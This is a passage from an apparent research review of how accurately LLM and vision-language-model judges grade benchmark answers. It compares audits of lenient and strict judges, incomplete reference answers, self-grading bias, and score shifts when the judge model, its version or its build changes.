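The human audit supports this suspicion. On questions about several conversations, dates and durations, the judge accepted and the rules rejected about 5.3% of responses, but human graders found only 3 false accepts. These questions made up 47% of the 585 responses in the comparison with GPT-5.4-mini. If they made up a similar share of the human sample, a false-accept rate of 5.3% would have produced about 12. The sample is small and deliberately uneven, but the rules probably overstate the judge's leniency on these questions. The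 rules may also have caused part of the three wordy systems' fall, which could only be settled by having people regrade those systems' responses.

The rules are easier to justify for the order of events, because a sequence with two events swapped is wrong on any reading. They also did well on refusals, where a search for the set phrases agreed with human judgments on 95.90% of responses in the newer runs.

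Rules can accept wrong answers too. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rule that accepts answers off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more. But rules more often reject correct answers, so the judge's inflation on these question types is probably below 4.4 points. The rescoring leaves out the 362 questions about details and changing preferences, whose answers have no fixed form. People found 16 of the 29 false accepts among those questions, so the benchmark-wide figure could be higher or lower.

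### Answers of one to three words

The MemLens judge was also more lenient toward answers of one to three words. The grading criterion for questions about a detail gives the point if the response contains the "core information" of the reference. Suppose the reference is "baseball cap" and the response is "cap". A lenient judge can accept this as close enough, and the response contains no other detail that could prove it wrong. A full sentence that mentioned "a knitted cap" would give the judge a clear reason to reject it.

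The developers reversed the false accepts that they traced to this bias in six models, and the published scores include the correction. They do not name the models or report how much the scores changed. Correcting these models alone is fair only if the others had no such errors, and the correction misses any errors that nobody looked for. The developers also acknowledge that the correction does not remove the judge's leniency toward partial matches and wordy answers, so that leniency still inflates the published scores.

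### VisualNeedle's audit, run by run

VisualNeedle's judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also sees the image, and its prompt is stricter about content than MemLens's. The judge should ignore formatting, units, added explanation and the difference between simplified and traditional Chinese characters, but reject any answer that differs in a number, colour, code or named entity.

The judge still accepted wrong answers. One question asked for the second item to the left of a monkey, and the reference was "Cat". The judge accepted "A Hello Kitty doll", which human auditors marked wrong. It also rejected a correct answer, in which a model copied four characters from a lucky charm but the reference contained only the first two. The image was probably little help in such cases, because the region with the evidence covers no more than 1% of the picture in 297 of the 300 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 16.33% of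 the questions right when it answers them itself from the whole image without a zoom tool, so as a judge it has to rely mostly on the reference.

The 1,800 responses in VisualNeedle's human audit came from six runs of 300 questions each. VisualNeedle reports each run's accuracy and its rate of agreement with the three reviewers, so the errors in each run can be calculated.

| Run | Automatic accuracy | Human-audited accuracy | Change | False accepts | False rejects |
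|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 33.33% | 28.67% | −4.67 | 14 | 0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 38.00% | 34.00% | −4.00 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.00% | 43.00% | −4.00 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.00% | 53.33% | −3.67 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main run | 55.33% | 52.33% | −3.00 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, additional run | 53.00% | 53.00% | 0.00 | 3 | 3 |

Accuracy fell in five of the six runs. It generally fell most for the weakest models, because they gave the judge more wrong answers to accept. If a judge accepts a fixed share f of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, then

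measured accuracy = true accuracy + f × (1 − true accuracy)

and the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f. With f at about 6%, the true 18.33-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's main run and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro should shrink to about 17.2 points, and the automatic scores put it at 17.33. A uniformly lenient judge therefore preserves the ranking but makes weak models look slightly closer to strong ones.

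However, the share f can vary for the same judge. VisualNeedle also tested the models without images, and GPT-5.2 scored 1.00%, or three answers out of 300. Even if all three were wrong, the automatic grading accepted only about 1% of its wrong answers. Without the image, a model probably refuses or guesses wildly more often, and a judge is unlikely to accept either kind of answer. A model that has found the right part of the picture makes mistakes that resemble the reference, such as naming a cat-like doll. An error rate measured in one setting may therefore not apply to another, even with the same judge and questions.

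VisualNeedle's main results average the automatic grades from three runs, without adjusting for the audit. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 56.00%, while the majority answer of three people was right on 63.00% of the questions. If the main run's correction applied to the average, Gemini would score about 53%, and its gap to the human score would grow from 7 points to about 10, unless lenient grading also raised the human score.

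### Judges grading their own model

Both benchmarks use a judge that is also one of the tested models. Comparing the grades it gives itself with those it gives other models cannot reveal favouritism, because its own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to earlier measurements and proposes comparing the judge's score for its own answers with a trusted verdict on the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how the model's own judge ranks an answer with how outside judges rank the same answer.

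VisualNeedle's audit works like the method in *Beyond the Surface*, with human reviewers supplying the trusted verdicts. The automatic grading accepted 12 of the 284 wrong answers (4.2%) from Gemini 3.1 Pro's two runs and 49 of the 723 (6.8%) from the other four runs. Favouritism toward Gemini 3.1 Pro would have produced the opposite pattern. The grading accepted 7.4% of wrong answers from the closely related Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro and 6.3% from ByteDance's two Doubao models, a difference too small to mean much.

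The audit is too small to rule out a modest bias, though. The same model answered the same questions in both runs, yet the main run had nine false accepts and the additional run had three, so these counts vary considerably by chance. The reviewers also checked only runs in which the models could zoom in. The developers report no clear evidence of systematic self-favouring in the two runs, and do not extend that finding to other settings.

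MemLens compares its Qwen judge with an outside judge, GPT-5.4-mini, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* does. Qwen graded responses from Qwen models 3.00 points more generously than GPT-5.4-mini did, and responses from other models 2.70 points more generously. MemLens reports the difference as 0.33 points, well below its preset 3-point threshold for concern. But the two judges disagreed on only about 29 of the 800 responses, so few that the test would often miss a bias of one or two points. The test also groups all Qwen models together, so it cannot isolate how the judge treats its own answers.

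*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), by contrast, found that every VLM judge favoured its own output, with or without references. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a predecessor of VisualNeedle's judge, and references changed the size of the bias in most cases. A short reference and a yes-or-no verdict may limit this bias, which would explain the reassuring results from the two benchmarks, but neither benchmark tested that explanation.

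### How high agreement hides one-sided errors

VisualNeedle's automatic grading inflated accuracy by 3.2 points despite a kappa of 0.93, because false accepts and false rejects both lower agreement but offset each other in measured accuracy. The 64 grading errors in 1,800 responses could have shifted accuracy by anywhere from −3.6 to +3.6 points. The shift was near the top of that range because 61 of the errors were false accepts.

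Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors favor one direction. If the same 64 errors had split evenly, 32 each way, the automatic accuracy would have matched the human one exactly, and kappa would still have been 0.93. MemLens notes that its kappa of 0.86 exceeds 0.80, a common threshold for a reliable judge. Such a threshold limits the number of errors but not their direction.

Judges can be just as one-sided in rejecting correct answers. *LazyMem* (2026) tests methods for giving AI agents a long-term memory. On one of its two datasets, people disagreed with the automatic judge on 294 of 3,768 verdicts, and in 293 of those cases the judge had rejected a correct answer. The judge's agreement rate of 92.20% is close to that of the MemLens judge, but the scores it gave were too low.

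*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts. The table shows this share for the four audits. The error counts for the MemLens rules are approximate and are based on the assumption that the rules are correct.

| Audit | Responses | Agreement | False accepts | False rejects | Leniency | Shift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
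| VisualNeedle, human reviewers | 1,800 | 96.4% | 61 | 3 | 95% | +3.2 |
| MemLens, human raters | 484 | 93.6% | 29 | 2 | 94% | +5.6 |
| MemLens, fixed rules | 12,234 | 93.6% | 660 | 120 | 85% | +4.4 |
| *LazyMem*, human raters | 3,768 | 92.2% | 1 | 293 | 0.3% | −7.7 |

Judges' errors are not always this lopsided. In *SLMJury* (2026), a text-only test of small judges, 60% to 65% of the best three judges' errors were false accepts, so many of their errors would cancel out. On *LazyMem*'s other dataset, where the judge agreed with people on 97.38% of verdicts, false accepts and false rejects were roughly balanced. Correcting them still moved individual methods' scores by −2 to +4 points, because the errors balanced across all methods combined but not within each one.

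## Judges that reject correct answers: strict grading and incomplete references

An LLM judge can also understate a model's accuracy, as the *LazyMem* judge did by rejecting 293 correct answers. Sometimes the judge is stricter than people. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), a VQA study, GPT-4o rejected "1010" as the time on a 24-hour clock because it lacked the colon in "10:10", but human graders accepted it.

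In other cases the judge applies the reference correctly, but the reference is wrong. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, describe a question that asks for the largest city in Ohio. The dataset's references name Cleveland, which is no longer the largest, so the correct answer, Columbus, is marked wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that bases its verdict on the reference it receives, so by that definition rejecting "Columbus" is not a judging error.

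Overly strict judges and incomplete references both cause false rejects, but they need different fixes. A new prompt or a better judge may fix excessive strictness, while an incomplete reference needs more answers or independent evidence. Few audits separate the two causes cleanly, but in principle an auditor can do so by giving a person exactly what the judge saw. If the person accepts the answer, the judge was too strict. If the person also rejects it, but someone who checks the facts or the image accepts it, the reference was incomplete.

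### Strict grading on questions about fire-safety law

The fullest published table comes from a benchmark without images. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official replies. GPT-4o graded the LLMs' answers against those replies. Under its prompt, an answer scored 1 if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the reply, and 0 otherwise.

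Two of the researchers then graded GPT-4o's own answers by hand and agreed closely (kappa 0.88). The table gives shares of all graded answers.

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.20% | 0.90% | 62.10% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.80% | 27.10% | 37.90% |
| Total | 72.00% | 28.00% | 100% |

GPT-4o scored its own answers at 62.1% accuracy, while human graders scored them at 72.0%. The answers it accepted were nearly always correct (98.6% precision), but it rejected 15% of the correct answers, and more than a quarter of the answers it rejected were correct. Any bias toward its own answers was therefore too weak to offset its strictness.

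A strict judge lowers the scores of strong models the most, because they have more correct answers that it can wrongly reject. At the error rates in this table, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 76.8%, while one with a true accuracy of 20% would score 19.6%. Like uniform leniency, strictness shrinks the measured gap between strong and weak models.

Chae and colleagues explain the false rejects in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that the judge may reject an answer that is consistent with the facts but underspecified. Elsewhere they write that false rejects mostly occurred when the official reply was short and the model gave more detail.

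Their printed example fits both descriptions. Someone asked whether any parts of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air can go without fire detectors. The official reply said that the ramp may count as a place like a barn, where moving air stops detectors from working properly, and advised asking the local fire station. GPT-4o listed all eight kinds of exempt place in the technical standard. The list is longer than the reply and includes the right exemption, but doesn't identify the one that applies to the ramp. The human graders accepted the answer and the judge rejected it. I think a reasonable grader could agree with the judge.

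The examples are less reliable than the table. The explanation printed beside the one false accept describes a judge that was too harsh about a missing ministry name, which would be a false reject.

Part of the 9.9-point gap may come from incomplete references rather than strictness. The human graders had the relevant legal documents, while the judge had only the question, the official reply and the answer. If an answer added a correct detail that the reply omitted, only the human graders could look it up. The table doesn't show how much of the gap this explains.

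Benchmark designers also choose how strict a judge should be. In *VISTAQA* (2026), a VQA benchmark where models mark the visual evidence for their answers, the judge prompt calls for strict grading and the rejection of incomplete or overly vague answers. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026) uses a prompt that allows vague answers if they include the reference's key information and add no errors. "Dog" for a Newfoundland dog, the kind of answer Ging and colleagues handled with a follow-up question, would probably fail under the *VISTAQA* prompt but might pass under the other.

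### What happens when the references omit the answer

Feng and colleagues measured the effect of incomplete references on short factual questions, again without images. They used EVOUNA, which contains answers from five systems, including GPT-4 and New Bing, with reference lists and labels based on those references. They drew 998 answers, about half labeled correct in EVOUNA and half incorrect. For 400 of these, two annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves.

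By one estimate, about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are wrong. So matching a reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but failing to match one is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

They then compared several graders' scores with the annotators' verdicts. The LLM judges all ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the reference list as their only evidence. Some graders give partial credit, so the table shows the average credit each gave to wrong answers and withheld from correct ones.

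| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% | 41.6% |
| Substring match | 5.8% | 28.4% | 17.1% |
| Judge, correct or incorrect | 2.7% | 19.8% | 11.2% |
| Judge, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 6.2% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

FactForm is Feng and colleagues' own grader. They estimate that about 64% of the 998 answers were factually correct, but the judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" would give an accuracy of about 52.5%, nearly 12 points too low. The gap could well be smaller on an ordinary benchmark, because this sample was deliberately chosen to include many answers that are wrong according to the references.

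Most of the judges' false rejects seem to come from the references. In earlier tests on 624 answers, the correct-or-incorrect judge accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones. Most of those rejections involved incomplete references. Feng and colleagues also looked at 26 answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect but their own annotators judged correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

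A similar split appears in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures. Its individual judges rejected about 5% of the answers that people labelled simply correct, compared with 25% to 29% of those that people considered valid but different from the reference.

### Fact-grounded grading

FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference and looks for independent evidence when the answer matches none. An LLM first writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, and a second call condenses the retrieved passages into a short note. Neither step is given the answer, so the answer cannot bias the search toward evidence that supports it.

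The judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form in a fixed order. It records whether the answer commits to a single response, how that response relates to the references, and what the note implies about it. If the response differs from the references and the note has no relevant information, the judge uses its own knowledge. Finally, it checks whether the answer makes a false statement about what the question asks.

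A program converts the form into a score. An answer that matches a reference gets 1. Otherwise, it gets 1 if the note supports it, 0 if the note contradicts it, and 0.75 if only the judge's own knowledge supports it. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's direct estimate of whether the answer is correct. "Columbus" gets 1.00 because the note confirms it.

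Retrieved facts also helped the ordinary judges, but not as much. When Feng and colleagues added the note to the judges' evidence, the average error in the last column fell to between 9.5% and 9.7%. Without any note, FactForm's error was 8.7%, so part of its advantage comes from the form and the judge's own knowledge.

FactForm has clear limits. It accepted "9" where the right answer was 8, because of a loosely worded note that a gale covers forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort wind scale. It cost about 0.34 cents per answer, around four times as much as a reference-only judge. With a different judge model, GPT-6.1 Terra, its average error was no lower than that of the ordinary judges on the answers that all of them scored. In the pilot study, the plain correct-or-incorrect judge had an error of 4.6%, against 6.9% for FactForm, so the added complexity may not help where the references are good.

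A judge can use Wikipedia to check which city is the largest in Ohio, but not what a particular photograph shows. In VQA, the natural source of independent evidence is the image.

### VizWiz: valid answers that nobody recorded

VizWiz is a dataset of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about photos they took with their phones. Each question has ten recorded answers. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) used 500 of these questions to test whether the quality of a model's explanation shows that its answer is right. One of their measures, visual fidelity, is the share of visual details in the explanation that a second model confirms in the image.

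The measure barely separated GPT-4o's correct answers from its incorrect ones on VizWiz, and combining it with the paper's other measure gave the incorrect answers higher scores than the correct ones. To find out why, an expert inspected 20 random answers per model that had been marked incorrect despite a visual fidelity above 0.9. The expert found that 12 of GPT-4o's answers were valid, compared with 5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 3 of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's.

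GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" for a photograph whose references included "tall buildings" and "skyscrapers". For a setup screen with the references "windows" and "windows 7 home premium", it answered with the title on the screen, "set up windows". Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "keyboard" when asked what a blurry picture showed. The picture did include a keyboard, but the annotators had named the computer screen next to it.

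He and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to answer style, since GPT-4o gave more specific answers and the others gave shorter, simpler ones. Accuracy alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored almost the same on these questions (84.0% and 83.8%). So incomplete references can penalise one model more than another that is about equally accurate.

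The 60% figure for GPT-4o is rough because it comes from only 20 cases, so the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The sample also covers only answers marked wrong that had high visual fidelity, where valid answers are most likely. If 60% of all GPT-4o's answers marked wrong were valid, its accuracy would rise to 93.6%, but the real correction is probably smaller.

He and colleagues do not mention using an LLM judge for marking, so their results are evidence about the references, not about judges. A text-only judge given the same references could not confirm that the picture shows Toronto or a keyboard.

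### One reference or several in medical questions

An obvious fix is to collect more references. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on patients' questions about photographs of wounds and skin conditions. Doctors wrote several reference answers for each question, mostly a sentence or a paragraph long, so this is not short-answer VQA. Two LLM judges rated VLMs' answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows how closely their ratings of the English answers correlated with those of practising doctors, averaged over three correlation coefficients.

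| References | Wounds, GPT-4o | Wounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Skin, GPT-4o | Skin, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (judge sees the images) | 0.242 | 0.193 | 0.184 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.248 | 0.422 | 0.443 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.293 | 0.390 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.371 | 0.380 | 0.414 |

On wounds, each additional reference raised the correlation. On skin conditions, one reference raised it a great deal, but three did slightly worse than one. Yim and colleagues suggest that the skin references vary too much, sometimes giving several different answers to one question. Adding references helps only if they are all acceptable answers. Even the highest correlation was modest, and giving the judge the images did not make up for the lack of a reference.

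Another of their experiments tested strictness more directly. GPT-4o graded one doctor's answer about a wound against the other two doctors' answers. The English answers averaged 0.55 out of 1, although human experts accepted 97.5% of their colleagues' answers. So the two reference answers left out much of what a third expert might reasonably say, or the judge demanded too close a match.

The judge gave GPT-4o's own answers to the English wound questions an average score of 0.61, while people gave them 0.86. The judge ranked GPT-4o above the doctors, but people ranked the doctors higher. The model had a small advantage in the judge's scoring because the judge compared GPT-4o's answers with three references instead of two.

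On the Chinese version, the judge was too lenient with GPT-4o's answers, giving them 0.78 where people gave 0.66. The reversal from the English version may be partly due to different human grading standards, since the English raters could depart from the references while the Chinese rater scored consistency with them.

### How many VQA judges scored below people

At least four VQA studies report a judge that gave less credit than human graders did: *MORQA* (on its English wound questions), *Clarify or Answer*, and two other medical studies. Three of the four are medical, so there is little evidence about everyday photographs.

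In *Clarify or Answer*, the GPT-4o judge agreed with people on 82% of answers, and most disagreements occurred because the judge was stricter. It rejected an answer over a missing colon, as well as answers that relied on common sense. For example, it rejected "the stock is performing well" for a picture with green text, for lack of more evidence about the market.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) used a small judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had 90.6% precision and 75.3% recall against human labels. The judge therefore accepted about 17% fewer answers as correct than people did.

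*GRASP* (2026), also on medical images, had two physicians label 200 reference-answer pairs. They agreed on 179 pairs, and the judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, differed from them on 11. In 10 of those, the judge rejected an answer the physicians considered equivalent to the reference.

Other VQA judges don't lean toward rejecting correct answers. VisualNeedle's judge was too lenient, and human reviewers in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) complained that the judge was too lenient toward incomplete responses. In *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a GPT-5-mini judge that saw the image agreed with a human on 342 of 348 answers. It wrongly accepted three answers and wrongly rejected three.

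However, the human in that last audit, like the judge, checked whether the answer meant the same as the reference. If a reference omitted a valid answer, both would reject that answer and the audit would count this as agreement. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, gave its human reviewers an extra label for responses more precise than the reference, and counted those as correct. This kind of label lets an audit separate some gaps in the references from the judge's mistakes.

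## What happens to the score when the judge is changed

Human grading is slow, so many researchers test a judge by replacing it with another LLM. The VLM's answers stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the judging. This test can't show which judge is right, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), a text-only study, points out. The study's two judges ranked methods for predicting wrong answers almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.906 to 0.995, but for one model they agreed on only 71.86% of the individual responses.

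### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of video answers

Researchers who tested VLMs on video were early users of LLM judges, and most used GPT-3.5. *MMBench-Video* (Fang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,998 questions about 609 YouTube clips, used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 rated each response from 0 to 3 for how well its content matched the reference. To compare judges, the researchers had five judges score two VLMs, and two of the researchers rated the responses to 100 of the questions by hand. The error columns show the average distance between the judge's rating and the human one.

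| Judge | Video-LLaVA's score | GPT-4o's score | Gap | Error on Video-LLaVA | Error on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 1.80 | 2.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.685 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 1.05 | 1.62 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.295 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.255 |
| Qwen2-72B | 1.15 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.320 |

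GPT-3.5 mostly gave ratings of 2 and 3, so Video-LLaVA received 60% to 70% of the possible marks from it, compared with only 30% to 35% from GPT-4. The two GPT-3.5 versions differed by about 0.3 points on both VLMs, Video-LLaVA and GPT-4o, and the newer version was further from the human ratings. The two GPT-4 versions differed by 0.15 points on Video-LLaVA and 0.01 on GPT-4o.

All five judges ranked GPT-4o above Video-LLaVA, but the gap between the two models was about twice as large under GPT-4 as under GPT-3.5. As with *VisualNeedle*'s judge, leniency raised the weaker model's score most. The human ratings covered only 100 questions and came from people who had designed the benchmark. However, GPT-3.5's errors were more than twice as large as GPT-4's, and that difference is too large to blame on the raters.

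The version of the judge also mattered on older video datasets such as MSVD-QA, where the reference answers are single words. Those in *MMBench-Video* average 8.4 words. *FreeVA* (Wu, 2024) applied the image model LLaVA-1.5 to videos without further training. Researchers in this area shared a scoring script that used "gpt-3.5-turbo" as its judge, and by the time Wu wrote, OpenAI had pointed that name to three different versions. The table shows the accuracy of the larger LLaVA-1.5 model (13 billion parameters) under each version.

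| Version behind the name | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 82.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| June 2023 | 71.8% | 59.2% | 54.5% |
| January 2024 | 74.4% | 61.1% | 51.6% |

Replacing the March version of the judge with the June one lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 14.4 points. The January version then raised two of the scores and lowered the third, so no fixed correction could convert one version's scores into another's. Replacing the larger LLaVA-1.5 with the smaller one (7 billion parameters) lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.1 points with any of the three versions as judge. So the judge's version affected the score much more than the VLM's size did, but it hardly affected the comparison between the two closely related VLMs.

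Comparisons across papers were less reliable. The VLM VaQuitA's published score on MSRVTT-QA was 68.6%, from the March version of the judge. Compared with Wu's 59.2% from the June version, VaQuitA appears to be 9.4 points ahead, but when both are scored with the March version, Wu's system is 5.0 points ahead. Most of the earlier papers didn't name their version, so Wu had to guess it from each paper's date.

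The three versions' ratings differed by no more than 0.02 on a separate benchmark of longer responses, where GPT-3.5 rates qualities such as correctness and detail. A judge that is stable on one kind of answer may therefore be unstable on another.

### How much of the score the judge decides

In a hybrid score, the judge's influence depends on how many answers reach it. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MInfoVisQA*, measured this on a benchmark about charts and tables. They rendered 128 questions in various combinations of 24 languages, which gave 8,960 items per VLM. A script first accepts answers that match the reference, and a text-only judge, GPT-6-Astra, grades the others. With judge j,

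accuracy = 100 × (M + C_j) ÷ N

where N is the number of answers, M is the number of direct matches, and C_j is the number of non-matching answers that judge j accepts. Jiang and colleagues regraded four VLMs' saved answers with GPT-5.5 and with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and kept the prompt and references the same. All the figures below are percentages.

| VLM | Direct matches | Sent to the judge | Accuracy, GPT-6-Astra | Accuracy, GPT-5.5 | Accuracy, Qwen3.8-27B |
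|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.8 | 56.2 | 81.90 | 83.19 | 81.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.6 | 51.4 | 79.92 | 81.04 | 78.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.1 | 61.9 | 78.29 | 79.78 | 77.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.1 | 63.9 | 74.00 | 74.94 | 71.58 |

M is the same for every judge, so it drops out when one accuracy is subtracted from another:

change in accuracy = share of answers sent to the judge × change in the judge's acceptance rate

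Of the 5,721 GPT-5.6 Luna answers that went to a judge, GPT-6-Astra accepted about 59.3% and Qwen3.8-27B accepted about 55.5%. These answers made up 63.9% of the total, so the 3.8-point difference lowered accuracy by 2.41 points. If only a tenth of the answers had needed a judge, the same difference would have lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points. In Ye and colleagues' audit, only about 22% of the open-weight models' answers went to a judge, so switching to their second judge would have raised accuracy by about half a point.

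As a judge, GPT-5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6-Astra toward all four VLMs, by 0.95 to 1.48 points. Qwen3.8-27B was stricter, but unevenly. It lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.03 points (about three answers) and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.41 (about 216 answers), which widened Astra's lead over Luna from 7.90 points to 10.28.

All three judges ranked the four VLMs in the same order. Direct matches alone would have given a different order, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first, 4.8 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Comparing scores from different judges could also change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol's 79.78% with GPT-5.5 as judge is higher than Gemini's 78.78% with Qwen3.8-27B as judge, although each judge scored Gemini higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

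GPT-6-Astra also graded its own answers here, with no visible bias toward them. Its lead over Gemini was 1.98 points under its own judging, compared with 2.15 under GPT-5.5 and 3.08 under Qwen3.8-27B.

The stable order covers only four of the 25 VLMs, and these four are at least 1.2 points apart under every judge. Jiang and colleagues didn't regrade Kimi-K3, which scores 79.2%, between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol and less than a point from each. Four other VLMs score between 50% and 52%. A different judge could easily reorder models this close together. Jiang and colleagues don't claim the full ranking is stable, and they note that only human labels could show which of the three judges is most accurate.

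*DiffSpot* (2026), which tests whether VLMs notice small differences between web pages, had three judges each grade its whole leaderboard of 13 VLMs on 4,400 cases. The judges agreed closely on individual cases (kappa 0.92 to 0.94), ranked the 13 VLMs identically, and differed by at most 1.6 points in average accuracy. The published scores come from the strictest of the three, gpt-oss-120b.

Sometimes a score looks insensitive to the judge because the judge graded only part of it. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) reports that a small VLM led its closest competitor by 2.7, 2.9 and 2.8 points under three judges. That lead is an average over 17 benchmarks, but a fixed rule scores nine of them, so changing the judge could not affect those nine results. *Omni-Persona* (2026) similarly uses a judge for the answerable questions and a keyword search for the unanswerable ones. Changing the judge had little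 effect on the ranking by combined score, but more effect on the ranking by answerable questions alone.

### Two builds of one judge

Compressing a judge model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory, can change how it grades. In *Grounding the Ungroundable*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) tested their own system on *VISTAQA*, the benchmark whose judge prompt asks for strict grading. The benchmark's official judge is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They first graded the system's 1,157 answers with a compressed build of this model, then regraded them with the full build.

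The two builds disagreed on 56 answers, or 4.8%. Questions in *VISTAQA* either ask about something in the image or have a false premise, meaning they ask about something that isn't there and the right response is to say so.

| Questions | Number | Only the full build accepted | Only the compressed build accepted | Accuracy, compressed | Accuracy, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About things in the image | 843 | 24 | 10 | 56.6% | 58.2% |
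| False premise | 314 | 3 | 19 | 72.0% | 66.9% |
| All | 1,157 | 27 | 29 | 60.8% | 60.6% |

Most of these flips cancel out in the average. 27 raised accuracy and 29 lowered it, so the net change was (27 − 29) ÷ 1,157, or −0.17 points. If all 56 had gone the same way, accuracy would have moved by 4.8 points. The benchmark's main score, which also depends on how well a system marks the visual evidence, moved only from 48.40 to 48.14.

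The cancellation depends on the mix of questions. The full build raised accuracy by 1.66 points on questions about things in the image and lowered it by 5.10 points on false-premise questions. These effects cancel when about 25% of the questions have a false premise, and in *VISTAQA* 27% do. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each type, switching builds would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points. The false-premise flips are unlikely to be noise. If a flip were equally likely in either direction, a split as uneven as 19 to 3 would occur less than once in a thousand times.

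Neither build of the judge is reliable enough to check the other. For a false-premise question about how many people were carrying a red shopping bag, the reference answer was that there were 0 such people. The system answered "There is no red shopping bag in the image", and the compressed build rejected this, although it means the same thing. Ishraq and colleagues had also found that the judge rejected bare answers, so their system rewrites any answer of up to three words as a full sentence. Part of its score therefore comes from wording answers in a form the judge accepts, and another system that gave the same answers in one word could score lower.

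The judge also accepted some empty answers. In a trial run of a later version of the system, some large images failed to process and five answers came out empty. The compressed build accepted three and the full build accepted two. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but every such verdict is a false accept, and a script can prevent them by scoring empty answers 0 before they reach the judge. Ishraq and colleagues had not found this problem in an earlier check, in which they gave each question the answer to a different one and the judge accepted only 1.21% of the mismatched answers.

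### Two small judges with opposite errors

Changing the judge can change the order of the top models on a leaderboard when the judges are small and the scores are close. *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (Pourreza, Dagli et al., 2025) introduces QIVD, a set of 2,900 short videos in which people film something and ask a question about it aloud. The judge receives the question and its category, a full and a short version of the reference answer, and the model's response.

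Pourreza and colleagues collected human ratings of GPT-4o's answers to 300 of the questions and compared the totals with those of three judges. People accepted 64% of the answers, LLaMA3-8B 68%, Qwen3-8B 59%, and Qwen3-32B 57%. Overall, LLaMA3-8B was therefore too lenient and both Qwen3 judges were too strict, and the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was the furthest from the human total.

False accepts and false rejects can cancel out in these totals, so the number of wrong individual verdicts can't be worked out from them. Pourreza and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B as their main judge from this comparison, although LLaMA3-8B's total was slightly closer to the human total.

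They also published most of the leaderboard under both 8B judges. The table shows six of the 17 VLMs scored by both judges, all answering human-transcribed questions.

| VLM | Qwen3-8B as judge | LLaMA3-8B as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.07% | 64.69% | +4.62 |
| GPT-4o | 58.76% | 66.38% | +7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.07% | 66.41% | +8.34 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 56.38% | 59.62% | +3.24 |
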